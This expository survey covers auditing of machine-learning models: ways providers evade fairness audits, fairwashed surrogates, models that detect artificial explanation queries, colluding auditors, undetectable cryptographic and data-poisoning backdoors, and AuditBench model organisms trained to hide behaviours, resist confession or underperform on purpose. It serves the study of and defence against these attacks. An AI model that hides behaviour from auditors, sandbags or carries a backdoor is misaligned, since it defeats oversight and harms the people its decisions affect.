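Choosing queries cleverly helps only if the answer about one applicant restricts the possible answers about others. In a linear model it does. But some models are flexible enough to give any combination of answers, and then each answer reveals nothing about anyone else. For such models, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that the possible gaps after an audit span a range of

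2 − (share of group 1 audited) − (share of group 2 audited).

Only the number of people audited in each group matters, so no query strategy can restrict later changes better than a random sample with the same numbers. A gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the widest possible range is 2. If the auditor tests 200 of the 5,000 people in each group, the range is 2 − 0.04 − 0.04 = 1.92. The same conclusion holds for models that can fit any answers on the audit set and still predict well elsewhere, as many large models can.

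Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, turned this into a lower bound on how much a company can increase its gap after an audit of B people:

increase ≥ (N − B)/s_max.

Here s_max is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if changed, namely those refused in the favoured group and those approved in the other. The proof is that each changed decision widens the gap by at least 1/s_max, and the auditor can block at most B of the N changes.

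Suppose a lender approves exactly half of each of two groups of 5,000, so the gap is zero. It can widen the gap by approving the 2,500 people it refused in one group and refusing the 2,500 it approved in the other, so N is 5,000. With 400 queries, the possible increase is (5,000 − 400)/5,000 = 0.92. The increase is this small only if the auditor knows which group the lender will favour and queries only people whose decisions would change. With an ordinary balanced sample, half of the queries go to people whose decisions would stay the same, so the possible increase is 0.96. Limiting the increase to 0.05 would take 4,750 well-chosen queries.

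This bound is a worst case. It assumes that the lender can deploy any function and does not care about losing money. A lender that approved 96% of one group and 4% of the other would be lending almost without regard to who will repay. The bound also assumes that the auditor never returns. A second audit of 200 new people per group would immediately reveal a gap of 0.92, so regulators who repeat their audits without warning are in a much better position than the formula suggests.

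Real models also have less freedom. When Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased model that still agreed with the audit answers, the increases in bias were consistently smaller than the bound. For logistic regression, a simple linear method, on data about criminal defendants, there was very little room to increase bias once the audit covered more than about 50 people. Neural networks left more room. Godinot and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 when they audited a tenth of each of three datasets. Linear models were hard to manipulate on the two larger datasets, while the most flexible models allowed a range of almost 2 on two of the three.

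In his doctoral thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, Godinot reports that a provider choosing a model to evade audits usually lost less than 1% of accuracy, except with decision trees and linear models on the smallest dataset. An auditor therefore can't rely on a provider's wish for accuracy to prevent evasion, although that wish probably rules out the most extreme changes.

### Private labelled data

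An auditor who knows the right answers to some cases can check whether a provider's responses are suspiciously bad. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. The auditor collects cases with known outcomes from an independent source and keeps them secret.
2. It sends these cases to the provider and calculates the gap from the answers.
3. It also counts how many answers disagree with the known outcomes.
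4. If the gap is small but the error rate is above a threshold, the auditor concludes that the provider has altered its answers.

This can work because changing answers to close the gap usually makes some of them wrong. The auditor must keep its data and threshold secret, because a provider that knows them can search for a set of answers that passes both tests. Under the assumptions of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, such a set always exists. The outcomes in the data must also differ between the groups. If the outcomes show no gap, fair answers agree with them, and the auditor can't detect the manipulation from the error rate.

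The threshold has to allow for honest mistakes, and the provider can use that allowance to hide a gap between groups. Suppose a lender's honest answers are right in 80% of 1,000 cases, and the auditor accepts an error rate of up to 22%, which allows 20 more errors. Changing a randomly chosen answer adds 0.6 errors on average, because it makes a right answer wrong four times out of five and corrects a wrong one otherwise. The lender can therefore change about 33 answers, enough to hide a gap of almost 7 percentage points if each group has 500 applicants. It could hide more by changing the answers it was least sure of, since those are often wrong anyway.

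Garcia Bourrée and colleagues measured how much unfairness a provider could hide when predicting employment from US census data and classifying celebrity photographs. They applied four standard methods of making a model fairer, but only to the answers the auditor would see. This could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points. They then set the error threshold from the best accuracy they could achieve themselves and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. For recognising smiles, a task on which good models make few mistakes, the amount a provider could hide fell to zero. In the other three settings, it stayed above zero at every audit size.

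Lending probably resembles the harder settings, because even a good model often fails to predict who will repay. In addition, an applicant whom every lender refused has no repayment record for the auditor to use.

### Hiding the audit queries

Another approach prevents the provider from knowing which answers count. Godinot and colleagues describe a protocol for this in their 2026 paper:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set of cases.
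2. The provider runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, which commits it to them without revealing them.
3. The auditor secretly draws a random audit set from the candidates.
4. It retrieves the answers for that set by private information retrieval, which lets someone read an entry in a database without the database's owner learning which one.
5. It calculates the gap and compares it with the permitted limit.

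Suppose the provider has the answers 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor wants to retrieve the fourth. The auditor writes the list 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the fourth answer. The auditor encrypts its list so that the provider can do this arithmetic without decrypting it, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. For a database of one gibibyte (about a billion bytes), a retrieval takes about 0.12 seconds and less than a megabyte of traffic. The provider does not have to modify its model.

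The protocol forces a provider to falsify more answers, but this alone does not make the provider easier to catch. Suppose the limit is 0.10, the true gap is 0.11, and the auditor draws 200 people from each group out of a candidate set with 1,000 from each. The provider must now falsify 10 answers instead of 2 to bring the gap down to the limit. But 10 in 2,000 is the same share as 2 in 400, so 20 check queries still catch the provider about 10% of the time.

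The benefit comes from the provider's uncertainty about the sample, which forces it to risk either failing the audit or being caught. If the provider reduces the gap only to 0.10, the gap in a random audit set will exceed the limit about half the time. To pass with 95% probability when approval rates are near one half, the provider has to reduce the gap to about 0.03, which takes about 84 changes. Twenty check queries will then catch it nearly 60% of the time.

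Godinot and colleagues calculated detection rates for a provider trying to hide half of its gap, using seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They assumed each check query has an 80% chance of going unrecognised. With 50 check queries, detection rose from 68% to 90% for race in the data on criminal defendants, and from 20% to 36% for gender in data on credit-card defaults. For language in a set of social media posts, where the smaller group makes up 8% of the candidates, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

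These figures come from formulas, not actual attacks, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the provider erases its whole gap under the new protocol but only half of it in an ordinary audit. This assumption is made in all seven cases and accounts for the approximate doubling of the detection rate. The theorem behind the calculation also gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, not the minimum needed. A provider that accepted roughly even odds of passing could make half as many changes and would be no easier to catch than in an ordinary audit.

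The provider also knows the candidate set, so it could prepare fair answers for all 2,000 people and treat its real customers differently. The auditor can partly guard against this by making check queries as an ordinary customer. A cryptographic proof that the audited model is the deployed one would give more protection.

### Pooling several auditors

Hospitals, employers and civil-society groups may each have some realistic cases but too few for a precise estimate. Biswas and colleagues let them audit a model together without sharing confidential records. Each auditor i sends its own queries and reports four counts: the number of people in group A (Aᵢ), the number of them who got a positive decision (aᵢ), and the same two numbers for group B (Bᵢ and bᵢ). The joint estimate is

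gap = Σaᵢ/ΣAᵢ − Σbᵢ/ΣBᵢ.

Adding up the auditors' counts gives the same result as one auditor with all the cases would get. Averaging their separate gaps gives a different result, because an auditor with three people from group B would influence that group's rate as much as one with three thousand. Separate estimates can also be far off. In a test with 20 auditors whose data differed greatly, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 1.81, almost the whole possible range.

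Pooling is vulnerable because auditors cannot check one another's counts. Biswas and colleagues tested this with a language model that labelled online comments as toxic or harmless. Its rate of toxic labels was 23 percentage points higher for comments about Muslims than for comments about Christians. Two auditors colluding with the provider joined 20 honest ones and made the model pass as fair by reporting many harmless comments about Muslims that they had invented. Discarding unusual reports is a poor defence because it can also exclude honest auditors with unusual populations, whose data the audit needs.

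Auditopus compares each auditor's reports with its own earlier ones. The audit proceeds in rounds with a fixed number of queries, which limits how much any auditor can contribute at once. An honest auditor draws from the same collection of cases each time, so its counts remain statistically consistent. A colluding auditor that keeps adjusting its counts to cancel out the honest ones becomes inconsistent, and the honest auditors then give its reports less weight. This reduced the error in the estimated gap by up to 78% on average compared with no defence, and by at least 62% compared with standard methods for handling unreliable reports. Even when 49% of the auditors were colluding with the provider, no model with a moderate or large gap passed as fair. Models close to the limit were harder to judge, because a small error can change the verdict.

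These results assume that colluding auditors work with the provider but not with one another, although a provider that had recruited several auditors would have good reason to coordinate them. A consistency check is also poorly suited to catching a colluder who invents one plausible set of counts at the start and repeats it in every round. The main protection against such a colluder is the limit on queries per round.

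## Explanations as audit evidence

Ignoring a provider's explanations is wasteful if they are true, because a true explanation contains information about the model that the decision alone does not. If they may be false, the auditor has to check them, and checking can take more queries than the explanations save.

### What honest explanations save

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates how many queries an auditor needs when every decision comes with an honest explanation. The auditor wants to know whether changing only one feature, such as sex or postcode, would change the model's decision for some people. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of applicants who differ only in that feature. If 1% of such pairs get different decisions, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

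For a linear classifier, one query is enough to find the relative weights if the provider returns the nearest counterfactual. The classifier's boundary is flat, so the shortest path to it meets it at a right angle and is parallel to the weights. Suppose a lender approves everyone for whom 0.8 times income plus 0.6 times savings is at least 1. For an applicant with scores of (0.5, 0.5), the nearest approved point is (0.74, 0.68). The changes, 0.24 and 0.18, are in the same ratio as the weights. If a feature stays the same in the counterfactual, its weight is therefore zero and the lender does not use it.

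For this test to work, the auditor must know that the model is linear. For the toy network's applicant at (0.8, 0.4), the nearest refusal has a lower income and the same savings, so an auditor using the test would wrongly conclude that the network ignores savings. The provider must also let the counterfactual change the feature being tested. A lender that leaves sex out of its counterfactuals, because customers cannot act on advice to change it, would always pass a test of whether its model uses sex.

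Other explanations save fewer queries. An anchor gives the auditor a region in which everyone gets the same decision, so the auditor can label extra cases there without querying them. In the worst case, the region extends only in directions that reveal nothing new, and the auditor needs about as many queries as without explanations. With more typical anchors, the auditor needed less than half as many queries to learn a linear model of US census incomes. For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of tests that led to the decision. The auditor checks whether the path tests the feature being audited and, if not, changes the applicant's details to explore another branch. This can require as many queries as the tree has nodes, but Yadav and colleagues needed only 54 on average for a credit model with 1,030 nodes, compared with 905 for random testing.

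These savings disappear if the auditor has to check the explanations. Suppose the provider gives true decisions but may lie about its anchors. Measuring one anchor's precision to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 samples, far more than the 300 pairs that would have answered the original question. One query is enough to confirm that a counterfactual gets a different decision, but showing that no closer counterfactual exists is as hard as verifying robustness.

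### A fair-looking surrogate

A provider can also explain its whole model with a surrogate, a simple model that imitates it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how to choose a surrogate that hides unfairness. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

(1 − β) · disagreement + β · gap + c · length.

Disagreement is the share of cases where the surrogate and the model give different answers, and the gap is the surrogate's demographic parity gap. A higher β makes the surrogate look fairer but imitate the model less well. The program produces many candidate surrogates, and a dishonest provider can pick the most convenient one.

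On the census data, the model's gap between men and women was 0.13. The chosen surrogate had a gap of 0.058 and agreed with the model in 91% of cases. A feature-importance tool ranked sex second for the model and last for the surrogate. On data about criminal defendants, the gap fell from 0.17 for the model to 0.080 for the surrogate, but the two agreed in only 75% of cases, which should make an auditor suspicious.

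Deceiving an individual is easier because the surrogate has to match only the decision about that person. For each of 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected and whose neighbourhood in the data showed a gap above 0.05, the program found a rule list that gave her the same decision and had no gap among similar people.

### Detecting a fairwashed surrogate

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, look for fairwashing in the pattern of a surrogate's errors. Suppose a model approves 300 of 500 people in group X and 200 of 500 in group Y. An honest surrogate might approve 90% of the people the model approved and 10% of those it refused, in both groups. A fairwashed one could remove the gap in approval rates by approving 80% and 5%, respectively, in group X, and 95% and 20% in group Y.

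| | Approved in X | Approved in Y | Gap | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 300 | 200 | 0.20 | |
| Honest surrogate | 290 | 210 | 0.16 | 90% |
| Fairwashed surrogate | 250 | 250 | 0 | 86% |

Agreement hardly differs between the two surrogates, so it is a poor test. The error rates differ clearly because the fairwashed surrogate has to be stricter with one group and more lenient with the other. The detector, FRAUD-Detect, measures the gap between the two groups' error rates and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold.

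The honest surrogate also understates the gap. If its true-positive and false-positive rates, measured against the model's decisions, are the same in both groups, its gap is the model's gap times the difference between those rates, here 0.20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that some understatement is unavoidable whenever the model is unfair and the surrogate is imperfect, so the auditor needs a threshold to distinguish deception from ordinary error.

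That threshold determines whether the detector works against a provider that knows about it. For a model of the defendants' data with a gap of 0.214, a provider could find a surrogate with no gap that stayed below a threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 0.107. Shamsabadi and colleagues call the detector robust, but this is fair only for strict thresholds, which are more likely to wrongly flag honest providers whose surrogates happen to fit one group better.

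The detector also uses the model's real decisions for both groups. An auditor who has those can find the unfairness without the surrogate, by calculating the true gap of 0.20 directly. The detector is more useful for showing that the provider tried to hide the gap.

### Models that recognise artificial inputs

An auditor could avoid the provider's explanations by running LIME or SHAP on the model. Both methods query the model about artificial cases, and a provider can exploit this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models of the form

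e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Here f is the biased model that makes the real decisions, and ψ is a harmless one that answers the artificial queries. A separate classifier, trained on real cases and altered copies, tells the two kinds of input apart. In the tests, f used only race or sex, and ψ used a single unrelated feature. The table shows how often the attack moved the top rank from the sensitive feature to the unrelated one, and how often the disguised model made the same decisions as f on real cases.

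| Data | LIME misled | Decisions kept | SHAP misled | Decisions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants (race) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in US communities (race) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit (sex) | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

SHAP was harder to mislead than LIME, and the attack on it changed up to a quarter of the real decisions. Models built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, so an auditor gains something by using both.

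The attacks failed when the further classifier could not distinguish artificial cases from real ones, which suggests that a defence must make the artificial cases realistic. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one defence. But to make the cases realistic, the auditor needs to know what real applicants look like, and explanations that use only realistic combinations can assign importance to a feature that the model ignores, as conditional Shapley values do. An auditor with realistic applicants could more simply compare the model's decisions across groups. If the model decides by race alone, a few dozen real cases would reveal its very large demographic parity gap without any explanation.

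A provider may not need such tricks, because it can choose among legitimate explanations. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German credit data. In a constructed example, changing the comparison population moved almost all of a SHAP attribution from one feature to another. Changing the model can also change the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions but could produce quite different SHAP values for the same patient, even when their predictions matched. An auditor who discovered any of these choices could not easily prove bad faith, because there is no standard for which one is correct.

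### One customer, one explanation

A customer who deals with a provider remotely usually sees only one decision and one explanation, so the provider can deceive customers by making up a new rule for each one. If it refuses a woman because of her sex, it can look for a lawful rule that would also refuse someone with her income and savings, and present that rule as its reason. Exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on lawful features would refuse her, because every rule that approves her has an opposite that refuses her.

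Suppose a woman and a man both have an income score of 0.6 and a savings score of 0.3. The lender refuses her and tells her that it refuses everyone with a savings score below 0.5. It approves him and tells him that it approves everyone with an income score of at least 0.5. Each explanation fits that person's data and decision, so they can discover the lie only by comparing explanations and seeing that the two rules contradict each other for anyone with their scores.

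If a model uses sex directly, at least one such pair of possible applicants must exist, but the auditor has to find it. If 1% of pairs reveal the difference, the auditor must test about 460 random pairs to have a 99% chance of finding one. An auditor without explanations would run the same test, because it needs only the decisions. Explanations can turn unequal treatment into evidence of lying, but they don't make unequal treatment easier to find.

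### Checking local explanations with pooled data

Customers or campaigners could pool many decisions and explanations and check whether they are consistent. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how much data this check needs. They treat a local explanation as a region R around the applicant and a simple rule g that is supposed to match the model f inside R. For example, a lender might say that among people with similar incomes and savings (R), it approves those with an income of at least 0.5 (g).

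The local loss is the share of real cases in the region for which the rule gives the wrong decision:

L(x) = P(g(x′) ≠ f(x′) given that x′ is in R).

The auditor chooses a tolerance γ, such as 10%. The explainability loss is the share of all applicants whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ. The auditor has to estimate it from n randomly drawn applicants and the decision and explanation each received.

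The difficulty depends on the locality λ, the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation uses. To check an explanation, the auditor needs other people in the same region. If the region contains one applicant in 1,000, a pool of 1,000 applicants will include about one person from it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that for any method the auditor uses, some models and explanations require roughly 1/λ cases. They also gave a method that needs a number of cases proportional to 1/λ, although the multiplier grows quickly as the auditor demands more precision.

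Regions can be extremely small when there are many features. In one example, all cases lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and cases on the middle sphere get a different decision from the rest. A linear rule for a ball around a point on the outer sphere either gets at least a sixth of the cases in the ball wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. In 20 dimensions, this maximum coverage is less than one case in a billion, so the auditor would need about a billion samples.

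The example uses data that lie on spheres, which real applicants' data do not, so it does not show that lending explanations are equally local. Anchors for tabular data are designed to cover as many cases as possible, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check them when there are few features. Their bounds do not cover Shapley values, which have no region or rule. An auditor who can choose queries can also place test applicants inside the region instead of waiting for random cases to fall there. The result is therefore most discouraging for groups of customers who have only the answers they were given. Even if their check succeeds, it shows only that the explanations match the model locally, and a provider can still select accurate explanations that mislead.

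### Discrimination claims under EU law

EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, in which the decision-maker uses a protected attribute such as sex or race, from indirect discrimination, in which the decision-maker uses a supposedly neutral attribute that is informative about a protected one (*Mutatis Mutandis*, 2024). Explanations are poorly suited to proving indirect discrimination, because a claimant must show that a rule disproportionately affects a protected group. A bank's customer, for example, cannot see whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women (Zuiderveen Borgesius, *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, 2020).

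She could not learn this from a faithful explanation of her own case either. The toy network approved 75% of one group and 50% of another without using group membership, so a correct explanation would list only income and savings. Even proof of a disparity may not establish unlawful discrimination. A practice with unequal effects is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) explains in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, and feature attributions do not measure whether a rule is necessary.

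Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) compared what explanations reveal with these legal definitions in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, and concluded that explanations are useful in many cases but cannot be the only safeguard of fair outcomes. In a summary of the paper, El-Sharif (2022) explains that the methods cannot show that discrimination is absent, mainly because they are not designed to compare outcomes between groups and can be unstable or unfaithful.

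Explanations are more useful for accusing a provider than for clearing one. A lender has no incentive to invent sex as a reason for refusing a loan, so an explanation that names it is good grounds for further investigation, though not proof of discrimination. An explanation that omits sex is much weaker evidence of fair treatment, since a dishonest lender would leave it out and an honest one might discriminate through other features.

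Bordt and colleagues argue that once an examiner can query a model, the provider's explanations are redundant, because the examiner can test the decisions directly. This is right for measuring a gap between groups but too strong in general, because an explanation can suggest which feature to test first. If the suggestion is false, the examiner wastes only a few queries. The greater risk is that the examiner relies on the provider's explanations to decide what not to test.

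Explanations can also help people contest decisions about them, which is one reason Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals. Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that it would have approved her if she had missed one fewer payment. If she has never missed a payment, her file contains an error, and she can demand a new decision based on the correct data. Bordt and colleagues object that explanations help people contest decisions only if they are true, and a lender may prefer one that is hard to challenge. But this counterfactual is specific enough to test. If the lender corrects the file and still refuses her, she has evidence that its explanation was false or that it has since changed the model.

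## Auditing with access to a model's internals

An auditor who can inspect a model's weights does not have to rely on the provider's account of how the model works. Researchers disagree about how much inspecting the weights adds to what the auditor can learn from queries. This depends partly on what kind of flaw the auditor is looking for and who put it there.

### The dispute over black-box access

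Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model is least effective for finding rare failures, because the auditor has to guess which inputs matter. Gradients make the search more effective, even against closed models. Attackers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using an open model's gradients to generate text, then trying that text on the closed models.

White-box access also lets an auditor train the model further. Harmful abilities that a developer has tried to remove can return after training on a few examples, so further training can show the auditor what someone who stole the weights could do. Internal activity can also provide some evidence that a flaw is absent. For example, if an auditor's classifiers cannot predict from a language model's internal activity whether a user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to pander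 to users' politics. This is stronger evidence than a list of even-handed answers, although the classifiers may have failed only because they were too simple.

Cen and Alur regard the ability to query a model as the minimum an auditor needs, because knowing how a provider trained the model cannot replace it. The same training data or procedure can produce many different models, so an auditor who sees only these cannot tell how the finished model behaves. Training details are more useful for judging a provider's choices. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, and the company's data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An early audit of the algorithm's objectives might have made the company reconsider this weighting.

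Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much access it needs. Suppose the limit on a lender's approval gap is 0.10, and the auditor tests 200 applicants per group with approval rates near one half. If the auditor must presume that the lender complies, they can reject that presumption with 95% confidence only when the measured gap is above about 0.18. If the auditor must presume that the lender does not comply, the lender must show a measured gap below about 0.02. A measured gap of 0.05 therefore passes under the first rule and fails under the second. With 4,800 applicants per group, the thresholds are about 0.12 and 0.08, and 0.05 passes under both rules. The first rule gives lenders a reason to share as little as possible, while the second gives a compliant lender a reason to share more.

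For a test of approval rates like this one, Cen and Alur doubt that the auditor needs more than black-box access and a realistic set of applicants. This seems right, but they go too far in writing that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice. That holds only if the provider answers honestly and deploys the model it submitted. Their argument is also much weaker for flaws that appear only on rare inputs, the kind that concerns Casper and colleagues.

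### Models that agree on every sampled prediction

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) formalize the concern about rare inputs. They prove that two models can differ by any chosen amount (below the maximum) in how they respond to their inputs while matching on every statistic that an auditor could calculate from a test distribution of inputs, true answers and predictions. These statistics include accuracy and conformal coverage. After deployment, one model's accuracy can also be lower than the other's by any chosen margin below 50 percentage points.

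The proof needs only one unused input. Suppose the toy lender's application form has a third field, v, which is zero for every applicant in the test data. One model computes the usual score s, and the other computes s + 8v. Both give the same answers on all the test data, so no statistic computed from those answers can differ between them. If an applicant enters 1 in the field, the second model approves the loan whatever their income and savings. The difference is visible in the gradient in advance, because the score's rate of change with v is 0 in the first model and 8 in the second. In a simulation with the same weight of 8, activating the unused input cut accuracy from 0.82 to 0.41.

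The two models' statistics differ only slightly even if the input varies a little in the test data. In the simulation, coverage differed by less than 0.005 when the input had a standard deviation of 0.1.

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude from this that pre-deployment certification against such failures is impossible where outsiders cannot see a model's internals, provided the auditor has only the information the theorem allows. The theorem covers samples from a fixed test distribution, but an auditor with black-box access can also choose unusual inputs. One query with v = 1 would expose the second model. Choosing inputs helps less when the trigger is a combination of values. If 40 yes-or-no fields must all have particular values, there are about a trillion combinations to try. A secret phrase in a language model's input poses the same problem.

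The proposed remedy also depends on the auditor having a reference from a model it already trusts. Shakhovska and colleagues measure an explanation's "fidelity" by comparing the model's sensitivity to each input with a reference profile. This is different from faithfulness, since the gradient of 8 is a faithful description of the second model. The measure shows only that the model differs from the reference. If the provider supplies a reference from a model that is already compromised, the comparison shows nothing wrong.

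Shakhovska and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which Telegram messages people would forward most, and planted a rare cue in up to 80% of the training messages from the popular class. Adding the cue to an unpopular message then made the classifier label it popular 88% of the time, up from 28%. Coverage stayed near 90%, and accuracy on similarly altered data rose from 73% to 89%. The distance from the reference profile rose from 0.10 to 0.18, correctly indicating a change. But elsewhere they accept any distance up to 0.20, so this classifier would have passed their test.

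The check failed altogether on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A planted phrase worked in 99% of cases once it was in a fifth of one class's training examples. Integrated gradients on clean texts did not reveal the phrase, because it never occurred in those texts and so could not receive any attribution. An auditor can read the simple classifier's weights for each possible cue whether or not the cue is present, but may still need to find the right input first when auditing a language model, even with full access to its internals.

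### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

A backdoor is a planted flaw that activates on a secret signal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used cryptography to build backdoors that an auditor cannot find by testing the model on carefully chosen inputs, and others that remain hidden even from someone who has the model's weights.

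Their first construction uses a digital signature. A secret key produces valid signatures for messages, and a public key checks them but cannot feasibly produce them. Suppose a bank hires a dishonest company to train its lending model. The company adds a check that treats the last digits of the numbers in an application as a signature on the rest of it. If the signature is valid, the model returns whatever decision the company wants. The company can then sell customers a service that adjusts a few digits and guarantees a loan. An auditor can test the model on any application, but finding even one on which the altered model differs from the original would amount to forging a signature.

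This works for any classifier, so choosing queries more skillfully cannot remove the limit on black-box audits. Someone with the weights might still notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it.

The second construction hides from such a person too. It applies to networks of the form

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ),

where the trainer draws the inner weights gᵢ at random, and training sets only the outer weights wᵢ. The attacker instead draws each gᵢ so that its product with a secret vector k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the decision. The rigged weights look random to anyone who does not know k. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

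| Construction | Models covered | Who cannot detect it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Anyone limited to queries | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Rigged cosine weights | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine units | Anyone, even with the weights and training data | Some problems about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
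| Rigged ReLU weights | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Anyone, even with the weights and training data | Finding a planted group of mutually connected points in a random network is hard |

"Cannot detect" means that no efficient program can do so, although an auditor with unlimited computing time could. The assumptions are standard in their fields but unproven.

The result also limits certificates. Suppose a fast, sound verifier could usually certify that honest networks of these kinds are robust to changes as large as k. It could never certify the rigged ones, because adding k changes their decisions. It would therefore distinguish honest networks from rigged ones, which the assumptions rule out. So any fast, sound verifier must usually fail to certify the honest networks, even if they are robust.

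These constructions do not show that today's large models could contain such a backdoor. Developers train all the layers of a large network by gradient descent, but the rigged weights in these constructions stay fixed after they are randomly drawn. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor of the second kind could survive further training. The signature check can survive it, because they proved that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent does not change it.

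A bank can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose a form of randomised smoothing in which the change that activates the backdoor has little effect if the noise is much larger than that change. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, so the method, like a robustness certificate, works best when something outside the model limits how much an input can change. Goldwasser and others returned to removal without detection in 2025, in work on what they call oblivious defence. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, calls removal without detection the natural response for defenders who cannot obtain representative examples of the trigger.

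### Backdoors planted through training data

Kaneko's own result concerns attackers who can only poison the training data, for example by adding messages with a secret phrase and a false label. He assumes that the model can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels of such examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the model learned from can therefore run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's model cannot learn it either, so the backdoor does not work.

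He tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy secret rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models separated new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. A harder rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The backdoored models memorised most of their training examples but did no better than chance on new lists, and neither did the defender's. Three published backdoors for language models, which use sentence structure, writing style or word patterns as triggers, were also about as easy to reconstruct as to install.

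The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which is a serious limitation because an auditor usually does not know whether a trigger exists. Kaneko partly addresses this with an existing method that searches a model's weights for likely triggers. When the trigger was a set of up to eight strings that all had to appear, the defender could reconstruct the rule from the search results, though it usually needed more examples. With ten strings, most attempts had not succeeded after 10,000 examples, the limit.

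The result is more reassuring about outsiders than about providers. Someone who slips poisoned text into a public dataset may be able to influence the model only through that text. A dishonest provider can edit the weights or choose the random numbers, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, and Kaneko's argument does not apply to those attacks. An auditor who does not trust the provider cannot rule out a backdoor by inspecting the finished weights alone. The auditor also needs control over the training process or evidence about it, including the source of its random numbers.

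### AuditBench

To test how well auditing works, researchers use model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known flaw. In earlier tests, human teams tried to find the flaw. In one, three of four teams discovered a hidden objective, while in another, black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. Such tests are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer cannot take part again.

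In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in particular contexts.

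The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of these models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers added one of two kinds of training against confession. One had the model imitate conversations edited to remove the confessions. The other, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions, and it worked better. The researchers used every combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two kinds of training against confession, which gave 56 models.

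The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target model, and in most settings it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten correct. The agent audited each target model 16 times in each of 13 settings.

Three of the tools change how the agent prompts the model. Prefilling lets the agent write the start of the model's reply. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue raw text outside the chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second language model writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results to the agent.

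| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

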